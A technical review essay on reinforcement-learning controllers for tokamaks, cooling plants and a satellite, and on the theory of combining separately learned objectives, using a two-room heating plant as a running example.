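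DIII-D normally controls vertical position with a separate loop that runs at 20,000 cycles a second, and the team could leave it on alongside the learned policy. In one discharge they switched it off a second after the policy took over, and control was no worse for the remaining two seconds. In the same discharge, however, the outer edge of the plasma sat much closer to the wall than it should have. The heating was stronger than in the reference discharge, and the policy's coil currents were 15% lower. The reward may have contributed, because it averages the error over all points on the boundary, so a bulge on one side lowers the reward relatively little.

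Later policies, trained with an improved treatment of plasma pressure, performed better. Over 11 discharges, one of them usually kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm and the plasma's centre within 0.7 cm of its target, but the vertical position of the X-point was off by as much as 4 cm. In *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper on the same experiments, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues treat operation outside the trained range as a failure for the machine's protection system to handle.

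EAST is a superconducting tokamak in Hefei. Its coils are far from the plasma and their functions overlap, so changing the plasma's current, position or shape disturbs the other two. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang kept more of the classical system than the other teams did. EAST's isoflux scheme relies on magnetic flux being the same all along the plasma's boundary. A program estimates the flux at chosen points, and a controller drives the differences between the flux at those points and at the X-point to zero. Wang and Wang replaced only the PID module in this scheme and left the fast coils to a separate controller. Their reward adds scores for the flux differences, the magnetic field at the X-point and the plasma current, and subtracts a penalty for abrupt voltage changes.

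The reward had no term for the size of the coil currents. In the first discharge reported, the learned policy ran for 2.06 seconds, until the current in one coil passed 12.5 kA and the protection system ended the experiment. The protection system worked as intended, but the reward had given the policy no reason to keep the current below that limit. Moving a hazard out of the reward and into fixed logic keeps the machine safe, but the operators lose the run when the policy crosses the limit.

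Wang and Wang rescaled and filtered the X-point error before it reached the policy, a fix they call provisional, and did not change the reward. A later discharge ran to completion, and the policy also held a plasma at 350 kA after training around 250 kA. But the fix reduced accuracy at the X-point, where the field error was three to seven times larger in the two discharges with altered inputs at the original current.

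In a simulation of EAST, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) did include coil limits in the reward, using each coil's margin to its maximum current. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* describes how they trained one policy to raise the plasma's current and density and form its shape, while a conventional controller kept the plasma vertically stable. In the three episodes they show in detail, no coil went above 11.1 kA. They chose a smooth minimum over a weighted sum because a weighted sum lets the policy trade one objective for another, as the two-room example suggests. The worst point on the boundary dominates the shape score, so a one-sided bulge would lower that score sharply.

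The policy formed the intended type of plasma in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and held it to the end in 58%. At the highest target currents, it held the plasma to the end in 28% of scenarios, but the team thinks this region may be unreachable without extra heating. The policy also received a bonus for moving from a plasma that touches the wall to one that an X-point keeps clear of it. As a side effect, it stretched the plasma much faster around that transition than its targets required. Nobody had specified this behavior, but Adishchev and colleagues think it makes the transition smoother, and they may be right.

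### Only the vertical position

Other teams have given the learned component only one of the old loops. Dubbioso and colleagues (2023) studied vertical stabilisation for ITER, the international reactor project. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave a learned controller the vertical loop on a working machine in China. They tried this because 38% of 251 recent discharges on EXL-50U had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control had caused 77% of those disruptions.

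The reward is about as simple as a reward can be:

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

$Z$ is the plasma's vertical distance from the midplane. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the first distance minus the last, because the intermediate distances cancel. The policy therefore gets the same total for any route back to the middle, and only the discount factor makes a quicker return score higher. The reward has no weights, no good and bad values and no $\alpha$. Training took 100,000 simulated steps, compared with about 500,000 for each DIII-D policy, but the two simulators and tasks differ too much for this comparison to show how much a narrow reward helps.

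In simulation, the policy alone tracked a moving target with about twice the time-weighted error of the machine's PID controller, though it used lower coil voltages. Adding an integral term outside the network cut the error to less than half of the PID controller's.

On the real machine, the learned policy took over for a short window in more than ten discharges before the standard control system resumed. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the learned policy. Both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target, and the learned policy used less voltage every time. This comparison is fairer than most in this field because both controllers ran on the same plasma and hardware, although the learned policy always went second. In another part of one discharge, control visibly deteriorated when the plasma current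 began to fall, because the policy had not trained for that phase.

### Did coupling cause the merger?

Strong coupling between variables partly explains why the loops were merged, and it is the reason given for EAST. Wang and Wang argue that classical designers have to approximate the plant with a series of linear models and decouple the variables by hand, whereas a learned policy can coordinate all the coils at once.

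Elsewhere the stated motive is mostly to save labour. The TCV team wanted to avoid redesigning several loops for each new plasma shape, and Subbotin and colleagues complain about retuning PID gains and relying on a program to estimate the shape. A merged policy would save that work even if the loops hardly affected each other. Tracey and colleagues also observe that the objectives in this field tend to support one another. An accurate X-point helps to get the boundary right without making the plasma current worse. That makes a combined reward easier to satisfy here than in a building where two rooms compete for the same boiler.

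Whether a separate loop is kept seems to depend on speed. Vertical position depends on the same magnetic fields as the rest of the plasma, yet Wang and Wang left the fast coils out of their policy, Adishchev and colleagues kept a conventional vertical controller, and Xing and colleagues separated vertical from radial control, citing their different timescales. This fits the rule from the previous section that nested loops need well-separated speeds. The DIII-D experiment is a counterexample because one policy worked without the faster loop, but only for two seconds in one discharge.

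### Cooling plants

In commercial cooling, the learned component usually chooses setpoints in the outer loop. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of one in the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 values, including temperature setpoints and which machines to run. Ordinary controllers then followed the setpoints.

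Luo and colleagues set the reward to minus the energy the plant used, which on its own would favour switching everything off. They kept the other requirements in 24 separate constraints on future sensor readings. At each step, the software sampled 100,000 permitted actions, used neural networks to predict their consequences, discarded any actions likely to break a constraint, and usually took the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. To allow for uncertainty, it added a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks.

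The team tried to think of the constraints as penalties in the reward, but found it very hard to get anyone to name the right values. This is the weight problem from the previous section. Separate limits avoid this problem, but they are only as good as the predictions. The team accepted small violations and sometimes adjusted the system by hand.

The building management system also checked each action from the learned component and could change it before it reached the equipment. When no action looked safe, control went back to the plant's usual rule-based program, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. To measure savings, the team alternated the two controllers daily so that both ran in similar weather. With the learned controller, the campus used about 9% less energy and the mixed-use complex used 13% less.

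The evidence from data centres is harder to judge. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Google's 2016 report of a 40% cut in cooling energy, and the later criticism that nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. The economics survey doesn't count Google's system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That may be too strict, because Luo and colleagues, many of them at Google or DeepMind, write that their own algorithm is similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14 to 21% from a policy that learned from recorded data and then ran in a production data centre.

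Researchers have tried two ways of dividing the work in data centres. Some designs optimise computing jobs and airflow together, with a mechanism to reconcile their different speeds. Others give separate learners separate parts of the problem to keep the number of possible actions manageable. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. It doesn't settle which approach works better in a running data centre.

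### A satellite with an off switch

The University of Würzburg tested a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which turns a spacecraft to a chosen orientation and holds it there. Once a second, the neural network sets the torque of three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning the other way. The team trained the network only in simulation, varying the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% so that the network would tolerate errors in the satellite model.

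The job narrowed during the project. The wheels' speed estimates can be inaccurate below 350 revolutions per minute, so the original design had a second network that used magnetic coils to help keep the wheels out of that range. Early tests in orbit showed that the wheel network worked well enough alone. Safety and power rules also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. The team dropped the second network and retrained the wheel network to work without it.

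A separate module, the Safety Cage, compares the satellite's measurements with preset limits. If a measurement is outside them, the module turns off the learned controller and puts the satellite into a safe idle state. A satellite can drift for a while without harm, but a tokamak can't idle, because an elongated plasma is lost almost at once without vertical control.

Djebko and colleagues report robust steady-state pointing over repeated manoeuvres. They compared the learned controller with the satellite's own proportional-derivative controller (PID without the integral term) under the same conditions. The mission needed pointing only to within 17 degrees, so its engineers had not tuned that controller for high performance, which makes it an undemanding baseline. An earlier European project had planned the more cautious residual arrangement, but its full learned control loop never got beyond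 simulation and ground tests.

### The missing comparison

| Plant | What the learned part was responsible for | What stayed outside it | What the results were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV (Tracey and colleagues) | Current, position and shape | Forming the plasma | Earlier learned controllers |
| DIII-D (Subbotin and colleagues) | Boundary, centre and X-point | Fast vertical loop, when switched on | The target shape |
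| EAST (Wang and Wang) | Flux differences, X-point field and current | Shape estimation, fast coils, coil-current trip | Other learned runs |
| EXL-50U (Xing and colleagues) | Vertical position | All other loops | PID, just before in the same discharge |
| Chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | Energy use, within predicted limits | Equipment controllers, safety checks, rule-based fallback | Rule-based control on alternate days |
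| InnoCube (Djebko and colleagues) | Orientation | Safety Cage | The satellite's own controller |

The table's last column is its weak point. No team in the table trained one controller on a local reward and another on a combined reward, then ran both on the same plant. Luo and colleagues made the best field comparison, but they compared a learned controller with a rule-based one. If the learned controller does better, the reason could be the reward, the algorithm, the extra data or a mediocre set of rules. Turning off the vertical loop at DIII-D comes closest to testing the division, but the policy and its reward stayed the same.

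There are also few cases, and the people who reported them chose which to report, often while working for the organisation that built the controller. A team whose policy always failed to keep the plasma under control would have had less reason to publish a paper.

The fusion tests are very short. The DIII-D accuracy figures come from the last 100 milliseconds of 11 discharges, or 1.1 seconds of plasma in all, and the EXL-50U comparison covers 0.7 seconds under the learned policy. These tests are long enough to measure tracking error. At EAST, the effect of the missing coil-current term appeared after two seconds, but an interaction failure that needs an unusual combination of conditions could easily take much longer to appear.

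## When do separately learned objectives add up to a good overall policy?

Every plant in the table above ran a single learned policy. When a plant has two or more learners, each training on its own reward, training may never converge, or it may converge to behaviour that is bad for the plant as a whole. The theory of both problems is fairly well developed, although most of the experiments behind it use games and small simulated worlds.

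### Which learner depends on which?

Van Seijen and colleagues classify designs by whether one learner's policy changes the problem that another learner faces. Learner $i$ is independent of learner $j$ if its actions have the same effects whatever policy $j$ follows:

$$P(x_i' \mid x_i, a_i, \pi_j) = P(x_i' \mid x_i, a_i, \hat\pi_j) \quad \text{for all } \pi_j, \hat\pi_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the state as learner $i$ observes it, $x_i'$ is the next state, $a_i$ is its action, and $\pi_j$ and $\hat\pi_j$ are any two policies for learner $j$. A dependency graph has an arrow from each learner to every learner that depends on it.

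With no arrows, every learner converges just as it would alone. For example, a robot on a grid with one fruit can have one learner that controls east-west moves and earns a reward for reaching the fruit's column, and another that controls north-south moves and earns a reward for reaching the fruit's row.

Learners also converge if their influences on each other's rewards never form a loop. Suppose a robot has to catch a falling fruit in a basket mounted on an arm, which is attached to a moving body. One learner drives the body and earns 1 when the body is directly below the fruit. Another drives the arm and earns 1 when the basket catches the fruit. The arm's success depends on where the body goes, but the arm doesn't affect the body's reward. Both can therefore train at the same time, because the body's policy settles first and the arm's learner then has a fixed problem to solve.

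With different rewards, the same robot loses the guarantee. If the body's learner earns 1 for a catch and the arm's learner earns 1 for having the basket below the fruit, each learner's reward depends on what the other does. Whenever one policy improves, the effects of the other learner's actions change, so what that learner picked up earlier in training can become wrong. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

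Two heaters could have the same problem. Suppose both heaters in the two-room plant have learned components, and each chooses whether to preheat its room at five or six in the morning. Room 1 does better when the heaters run at different hours, because it then has the boiler to itself. Room 2 does better when they run together, because it loses less heat through the shared wall. Whenever heater 2 switches to heater 1's hour, heater 1 can do better by switching to the other hour, so the two could keep switching for as long as they keep learning.

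Engineers can make the learners take turns, freezing one policy while the other trains. But the convergence result for this method requires all the learners to have the same reward, and in the preheating example taking turns would only slow the chase. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest stopping after one round, or a few. The outcome is then well defined, but it depends heavily on the starting policies and on who trained first. In a common version, engineers train a low-level controller, freeze it, and then train the controller above it. For the two-room plant, that would mean training heater 1 on the full range of setpoints before the supervisor starts to learn.

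Learners that depend on each other can do well even without a guarantee. In the paddle game from the section on narrow objectives, two such learners, one high-level and one low-level, learned faster together than a single learner at all three screen sizes, averaged over five runs. But learning slowed when the high-level learner made suggestions too often, and when it made them too rarely, it couldn't get the paddle to roughly the right place.

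### Convergence to a bad result

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good overall policy, as the freezing morning example shows. Suppose both heaters are learning and the pipe from the boiler serves heater 1 first, so heater 2 gets whatever is left. The dependency graph has one arrow, from heater 1 to heater 2, and both learners converge. Heater 1 takes 2.5 kW and holds room 1 at 20 °C, while room 2 settles at 10 °C.

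If the boiler instead divides its 4 kW in proportion to the heaters' requests, each learner's results depend on the other's requests, and the guarantee no longer holds. If heater 2 requests 2.5 kW, heater 1 does best to request its full 3 kW, and heater 2 then does best to request 3 kW as well. Neither can then gain by changing its request. Each heater receives 2 kW, and both rooms settle at 15 °C. Although the requests are inflated, most operators would prefer this outcome to the earlier one that came with a guarantee.

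Van Seijen and colleagues give conditions for the combined policy to reach a fixed point, but they don't say how close that point is to the best policy.

### Several learners, one action

Sometimes the parts share an actuator. The boiler in the two-room plant might have one setting for its water temperature, and the rooms might do best with different settings. An arbitrator then has to turn two sets of preferences into one command.

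Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple way to do this when the global reward is the sum of the local rewards. Each learner keeps Q-values for its own reward and reports one for every possible action. The arbitrator adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

An arbitrator can find a compromise if the learners report a value for each action instead of recommending only one. Suppose the learner for room 1 assigns values of 0, 9 and 10 to water at 40, 50 and 60 °C, and the learner for room 2 assigns 10, 9 and 0. Neither learner would recommend 50 °C, but it has the highest total value, 18.

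Whether the totals are correct depends on how each learner estimates the future. In ordinary Q-learning, learner $j$ moves its estimate towards

$$r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum assumes that the next action will be the best one for learner $j$. That would be correct if learner $j$ controlled the plant, but the arbitrator controls it. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses Russell and Zimdars's name for this mistake, the "illusion of control". When the arbitrator adds up the estimates, it gets a sum of maxima where it needs the maximum of a sum:

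$$\sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every learner. Otherwise the left side is too high. With the water temperatures above, the left side is 20, while the best any real setting can achieve is 18.

Sarsa, another standard learning method, avoids the error by moving the estimate towards

$$r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a')$$

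where $a'$ is the action that the arbitrator actually takes next. Added together, these updates are the same as those of a single learner with the global reward. Russell and Zimdars show that local Sarsa learners reach a globally optimal policy and that local Q-learners generally don't.

The problem comes from taking the maximum locally, not from learning from hypothetical actions. *Locality Matters* (2021) describes drQ, a form of Q-learning that still converges to the global optimum because its updates use the next action with the highest total value.

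### Waiting forever

Overestimating future rewards can stop a system from doing anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example with two learners that have one goal each. The system can complete either goal or wait, but completing one ends the task, so the other is lost.

Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Completing goal 1 scores 1 from the first learner and 0 from the second, for a total of 1. Waiting scores 0.9 from each learner, because each learner's estimate is calculated as if its own goal comes next. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the arbitrator waits. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the system waits forever and earns nothing.

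For goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, this happens when

$$\gamma > \frac{\max(r_1,r_2)}{r_1+r_2}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when the goals are worth the same and 0.75 when one is worth 3 and the other 1. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. It resembles the old story of the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water, but an attractor can occur without a tie, and adding randomness to the choices doesn't remove it.

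Sarsa fixes this problem. While the system waits, each learner updates its value for waiting towards 0.9 times the current value, so the value shrinks towards zero. Eventually the total for waiting falls below 1 and the arbitrator picks a goal, say goal 1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 to the first learner and nothing to the second, which is correct for a one-step delay. The total stays below 1, so the system stops waiting.

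An attractor can also form when completing one goal doesn't rule out the others. In another of their examples, a robot stands against a wall with a fruit nearby in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, the summed value of a step towards any fruit is $0.9 + 2(0.9)^3 = 2.36$, while that of bumping into the wall is $3(0.9)^2 = 2.43$, so the robot bumps into the wall indefinitely.

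Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if no action is ever worse for any learner than losing a turn. Scheduling problems can satisfy this condition, but navigation problems usually don't. A valve that sends all the boiler's water to one room at a time looks safe for a similar reason. The learner for room 2 rates serving room 1 and closing the valve as equally bad, while the learner for a cold room 1 rates serving room 1 much higher. Serving room 1 therefore always has a higher total than closing the valve.

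### What should each learner expect to happen next?

A lower discount factor also prevents the trap, since a learner that gives little weight to future rewards can't overestimate them by much. If every move can be undone and no reward is negative, a discount factor of at most $1/(|A|-1)$ rules out attractors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is one third. But a learned heating controller that decides every 15 minutes couldn't use such a low discount factor to preheat a room, because a reward two hours ahead would count for only about 1/6,500 as much as an immediate one.

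Designers can instead change what each learner assumes about the next action. Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions. "Egocentric" planning is ordinary Q-learning, where each learner assumes its own best action will be taken. "Agnostic" planning assumes a random action. It has no attractors, because averages can be added without error, but it makes the system overly cautious. For example, a learner that assumes random steps would never cross a narrow bridge. "Empathic" planning assumes the action the arbitrator would choose, and it leads to the global optimum if every learner observes the full state.

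That condition conflicts with one of the main reasons for dividing the task, which was to let each learner observe less. The arbitrator's choice of water temperature depends on both rooms, so a learner that sees only room 1 has to guess that choice, and the proof no longer applies.

They tested all three in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man that van Seijen and colleagues had designed. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions. At the start, 75 of them each have a 50% chance of containing a fruit, which gives a reward of 1. Touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of −10. The game has about $10^{28}$ states, but a learner for one fruit location needs only 76 and a learner for one ghost needs 5,776. The arbitrator adds the learners' Q-values.

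| Assumption about the next action | Discount factor | Behaviour in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's own best (egocentric) | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close |
| Learner's own best (egocentric) | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and the quickest to finish |
| Random (agnostic) | 0.9 | Avoided fruit near ghosts and rarely ate all of it |
| Arbitrator's choice (empathic) | 0.9 | Near-optimal, though it struggled with the last fruits |

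The system that froze and the system that finished fastest had the same rewards, arbitrator and learning rule, and differed only in their discount factor. The divided system that van Seijen and colleagues had used to beat several single learners also had a discount factor of 0.4, so its success is little evidence about tasks that require looking further ahead.

The low discount factor makes the egocentric learners sensitive to noise, even in this game. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, these learners could no longer detect distant fruit, because its discounted value was smaller than the noise. The empathic learners did better even with noise of 100 times the variance. They also converged in every run despite seeing only part of the state, which is encouraging, though the evidence comes from only one game.

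The same paper gives a good reason to accept an imperfect division. It calculates exact values for three objectives on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits: the shortest route, the highest ordinary return and the summed egocentric values. Following the exact summed values gave clearly the worst route. But when a neural network learned the values from 1,000 examples, the summed values gave the best results, because the network could learn them more accurately. This advantage disappeared as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors formed.

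### Values on different scales

Adding up Q-values works only if all the learners' rewards use the same scale. It would stop working, for example, if somebody replaced the learner for room 2 with another supplier's learner, whose reward has the same shape but is ten times larger.

| Water temperature | Room 1 | Room 2 | Total | Total with room 2 multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
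| 50 °C | 9 | 9 | 18 | 99 |
| 60 °C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The compromise loses, although neither room's preferences have changed. The scale of each local reward still acts as a weight, even though using local rewards seemed to remove the weights.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no arbitrator can solve the problem of combining separately learned objectives in general. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) lists the five properties of an ideal arbitrator. It would work with any set of learners. If all the learners preferred the same action, it would choose that action. Its choice between two actions would not depend on whether a third was available. Multiplying one learner's values by a constant would not affect its choice, and no single learner would always determine that choice. If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator has all five properties.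 The proof treats the learners as voters and applies Arrow's theorem, a result about the impossibility of a perfect voting system.

The theorem's reasoning is easier to see from why the obvious ways around it fail. An arbitrator that uses only each learner's ranking avoids the problem of scale but may find no winner. If three learners rank three actions as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Multiplying the values instead of adding them also avoids the problem of scale, but it works only for positive values. In the table, 50 °C would win with 81 against 0 and 0, and scaling one room's values wouldn't change the winner. But a reward such as $-(T_1-s_1)^2$ is never positive, and two very bad values would multiply to a large positive number.

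The theorem is less worrying for an engineered plant than it sounds. It matters most when people combine learners whose rewards have no common unit. Adding two rewards is reasonable if one team writes both in squared degrees and a degree matters equally in each room. But if one reward measures temperature and the other measures valve wear, somebody has to decide how much wear a degree is worth.

Simpkins and Isbell respond to the theorem by giving up the last property. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, is a learner with its own reward for the overall goal. It learns which of the other learners should choose the action in each state, without using their Q-values.

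The test of Arbi-Q used a 5-by-5 grid where a rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf. One learner earned 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 for each step without finding it. The other lost 1 for meeting the wolf and gained 0.1 for each step without meeting it. Multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten made summed Q-values perform noticeably worse but had no visible effect on Arbi-Q.

The result is convincing, but it follows partly from the experiment's design. Multiplying a learner's reward by ten doesn't change its best policy, and Arbi-Q uses only the policy. The comparison was also scored by the arbitrator's own reward, which Arbi-Q trained on directly and the summed version didn't. The experiment supports the claim that local rewards can have any scale if somebody writes a good global reward for the arbitrator.

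The arbitrator may then need to observe the full state, which removes much of the saving. In the rabbit's world, the arbitrator's table of values is half the size of a single learner's, because it chooses between two learners instead of four directions. Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise, such as setting the water to 50 °C, because it always takes the action that one of the learners rates highest.

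A designer can also rank the objectives. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* adapts Q-decomposition so that a lower-priority objective can choose only among actions that are good enough for the higher-priority ones. Ranking suits a hard limit, such as the boiler's capacity, better than a trade-off between two rooms, because any strict ranking leaves the lower-ranked room cold.

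### Auctions

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) proposes that learned policies bid for control. Its example is a robot that feeds the cats in a shelter. Requests for food arrive and disappear unpredictably, and each has its own copy of a learned policy. At regular intervals, every policy submits a bid and its preferred action, and the highest bidder controls the robot for a fixed number of steps. Bids reduce a policy's reward, so a high bid is worthwhile only when the policy stands to gain a lot from control.

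A policy's control gain is its expected value if it wins the auction minus the lowest value it might get if it loses. In the version where only the winner pays, the policy with the largest gain provably wins in any equilibrium without random bids, as long as its lead and the maximum bid are large enough. Policies trained this way did much better than single policies in a simulation of the shelter and in two Atari games. The designers could also give each policy a simple reward for getting closer to its own target, which is hard to do for several targets at once.

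The auction is still sensitive to reward scale. If one policy's reward is ten times larger, its control gain is too, and it can outbid the rest. The largest gain also doesn't always identify the best action for the whole system. Suppose one policy gains 10 from control, and two others would each lose 7 if it won. The first policy wins the auction, although the others' combined loss of 14 exceeds its gain. Shabadi and Mallik call the result a greedy solution. Their policies also observe all the current objectives, so the reward is almost the only local part of the design.

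Another experiment, in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), weakly supports learned arbitration. A controller with specialised modules and a learned arbitrator had the best average score on a task that combined navigation with avoiding a predator, but that average comes from only three training runs. The arbitrator became very decisive about which module to use, though according to the paper, this doesn't guarantee that it switches at the right moments.

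### One learner with an itemised reward

If the aim is to understand what each objective contributes, a designer doesn't need several learners. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train one policy on the total reward but keep a separate value estimate for each term:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Every estimate on the right describes the same policy $\pi$, the one the learner is following. This avoids the illusion of control, and the sum is exact if the estimates are.

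They also measure how much each term influences a decision by removing the term from the total and checking how far that changes the direction in which training would push the action. A large term can have no influence. One example would be an energy cost in the undivided heating reward that stays the same whatever heater 1 does.

The itemised values helped identify specific faults. In a simulated moon landing, the predicted value of the landing bonus went flat just after touchdown, when it should have been rising. The bonus came many steps later, and the state didn't change in the meantime, so the learner had no information about how close the bonus was. Adding the time since the lander stopped moving as an input improved the predictions. In a simulated obstacle course, a two-legged robot tended to stand still early in training because the penalty for falling had more influence than the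 reward for moving forward. Gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 got the robot moving sooner.

Separate estimates are harder to learn than one total. A simple version did clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm on eight standard tasks, and matched it only after two changes to the training method. The designer still has to choose the weights, and the learner still needs the full state. The estimates describe only the current policy, so a designer can't use them to predict what would happen after retraining with different weights.

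Even so, before dividing a reward, an engineer could find it useful to train the undivided controller for heater 1 in simulation and look at how the boiler-overload term influences its decisions. If the term affects those decisions on cold days, removing it will change them. The check covers only the simulated conditions, so a simulator without freezing mornings would miss the term's effect on them and could make the term seem safe to remove.

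### When each part has its own actuator

The two heaters have a valve each, so nobody has to combine their commands into one action. That changes which of these results apply.

The dependency graphs apply directly. In the original two-room plant, heater 2 is controlled by a PID loop that doesn't learn, so heater 1's learner has a fixed problem to solve. Strictly, the learner's state should include the PID loop's integral term, which affects how much hot water heater 2 will take next. If a second learned component replaces the PID loop, the two learners depend on each other whenever the boiler runs short of hot water.

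The trap of waiting forever arises because each learner expects to choose the next shared action but doesn't get to. It mostly disappears here because heater 1's learner chooses heater 1's next command. That learner can still be wrong about heater 2, which is again the problem of non-stationarity.

Unfortunately, the guarantee of a global optimum disappears too, even with Sarsa, because nothing adds up the values. On the freezing morning, taking 2.5 kW gives heater 1 a reward of 0 and costs room 2 a squared error of 100. Taking 2 kW costs each room 25. An arbitrator that added the two would choose 2 kW, with a total of −50 against −100. Heater 1's learner has only its own column of figures and chooses 2.5 kW. (Difference rewards, which a later section covers, try to put the missing column into the local reward.)

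The problem of scale recurs wherever the parts share something, such as the boiler's 4 kW. Whatever divides that power is an arbitrator, even if it is only the order in which the pipes reach the rooms, and its rule determines how much weight room 1 gets relative to room 2 when both are cold.

Recent robotics research trains policies for separate actuators using more information than each policy has when it runs. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a robot's arm and gripper separate policies. They argue that training the two independently makes each one's problem non-stationary, even if both have the same reward. During training, a shared network evaluates both actions together, with one value estimate for completing the task and another for grasping. After training, the gripper policy uses only the wrist camera,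 while the arm policy also uses a side view.

Compared with an existing method, this raised the success rate from 60% to 80% at picking up and placing a tennis ball, from 60% to 90% with a banana, and from 25% to 95% at moving a block in simulation. The new system changed both the shared judging and the split values, so we can't tell from these figures which change helped more. Both policies also train on a weighted combination of the two values, so neither has a purely local objective any more.

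*SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, keeps the rewards more separate. Each part of the robot's action learns only from the reward terms it can affect, so a navigation reward changes only how the base moves. This makes learning more accurate if the list of which parts affect which rewards is right. In the two-room plant, an engineer writing that list on a mild day would probably leave room 2's comfort off heater 1's entry, and training would then ignore heater 1's effect on room 2 through the boiler in freezing weather.

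## How can control loops that work alone fail once they are connected?

The learners in the previous section had trouble because their policies kept changing. Fixed controllers can also disturb one another when they are connected through the plant, because one controller's commands affect the quantity that another controls.

Suppose the doorway between the two rooms stands open, and leave the boiler's limit aside for now. Once everything has settled, the temperatures change by

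$$\Delta T_1 = u_1 + 0.9\,u_2, \qquad \Delta T_2 = 0.9\,u_1 + u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are changes in the heaters' power, in whatever unit warms a heater's own room by 1 degree. If heater 2 stays at a constant power, an extra unit from heater 1 warms room 1 by 1 degree. Now let the PID loop on heater 2 hold room 2 constant. The extra unit would warm room 2 by 0.9 degrees, so loop 2 cuts heater 2 by 0.9 units, and this cools room 1 by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 degrees. The effect of heater 1 on its own room has fallen to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

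If fans blow most of the heat through the doorway, each heater might warm the other room by 1.2 degrees per unit. For every degree that heater 1 adds to room 1, loop 2 then takes away 1.44 degrees, which leaves the room 0.44 degrees colder than before heater 1 was turned up.

### A policy with the wrong sign

In this second plant, each heater warms its own room, so an engineer who tunes each loop with the other switched off would see nothing wrong. With both loops on, the controller for heater 1 adds a unit when its room is 1 degree too cold. After loop 2 reacts, the room is 1.44 degrees too cold, and the next correction makes it colder still.

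Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the learned component trains while loop 2 is running and treats it as part of the plant. It learns that turning heater 1 down warms room 1, and it scores well on $r_1$. Then the cut-out on heater 2 trips. Turning heater 1 up now warms room 1 again, but the policy still turns it down when the room is cold and up when the room is warm. If room 1 is slightly too warm when the cut-out trips, the policy drives heater 1 to full power.

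The plant with cross-effects of 0.9 is also at risk if loop 2 drops out, because the policy's corrections can then be too large. A policy trained to remove the whole error at each step has learned to use 1/0.19, or about 5.3 units per degree. Without loop 2, those 5.3 units turn a room that is 1 degree too cold into one that is 4.3 degrees too warm, and the swings keep growing. A policy that removes only a third of the error at each step stays stable when loop 2 drops out. With cross-effects of 1.2, smaller corrections only slow the failure, because every correction has the wrong sign.

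A heater at its limit can't respond to its controller, so its loop is effectively out of service even if no interlock has tripped. On the freezing morning, the boiler's 4 kW could leave heater 2 at its limit.

Retuning the neighbouring loop could also reverse the sign of the first command's steady effect. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on PID control, gives an example in which the second loop is purely proportional, with gain $k_2$, and this effect is $(1-k_2)/(1+k_2)$. The effect shrinks as $k_2$ increases and turns negative once $k_2$ passes 1. In the two-room plant with cross-effects of 1.2, the same calculation puts the reversal at a gain of about 2.3. A component trained while loop 2 had a low gain could therefore fail after a technician raised that gain.

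One remedy is to give the learned component an input that shows whether loop 2 is in service and to train it in both conditions. Another is to choose a different heater for each room.

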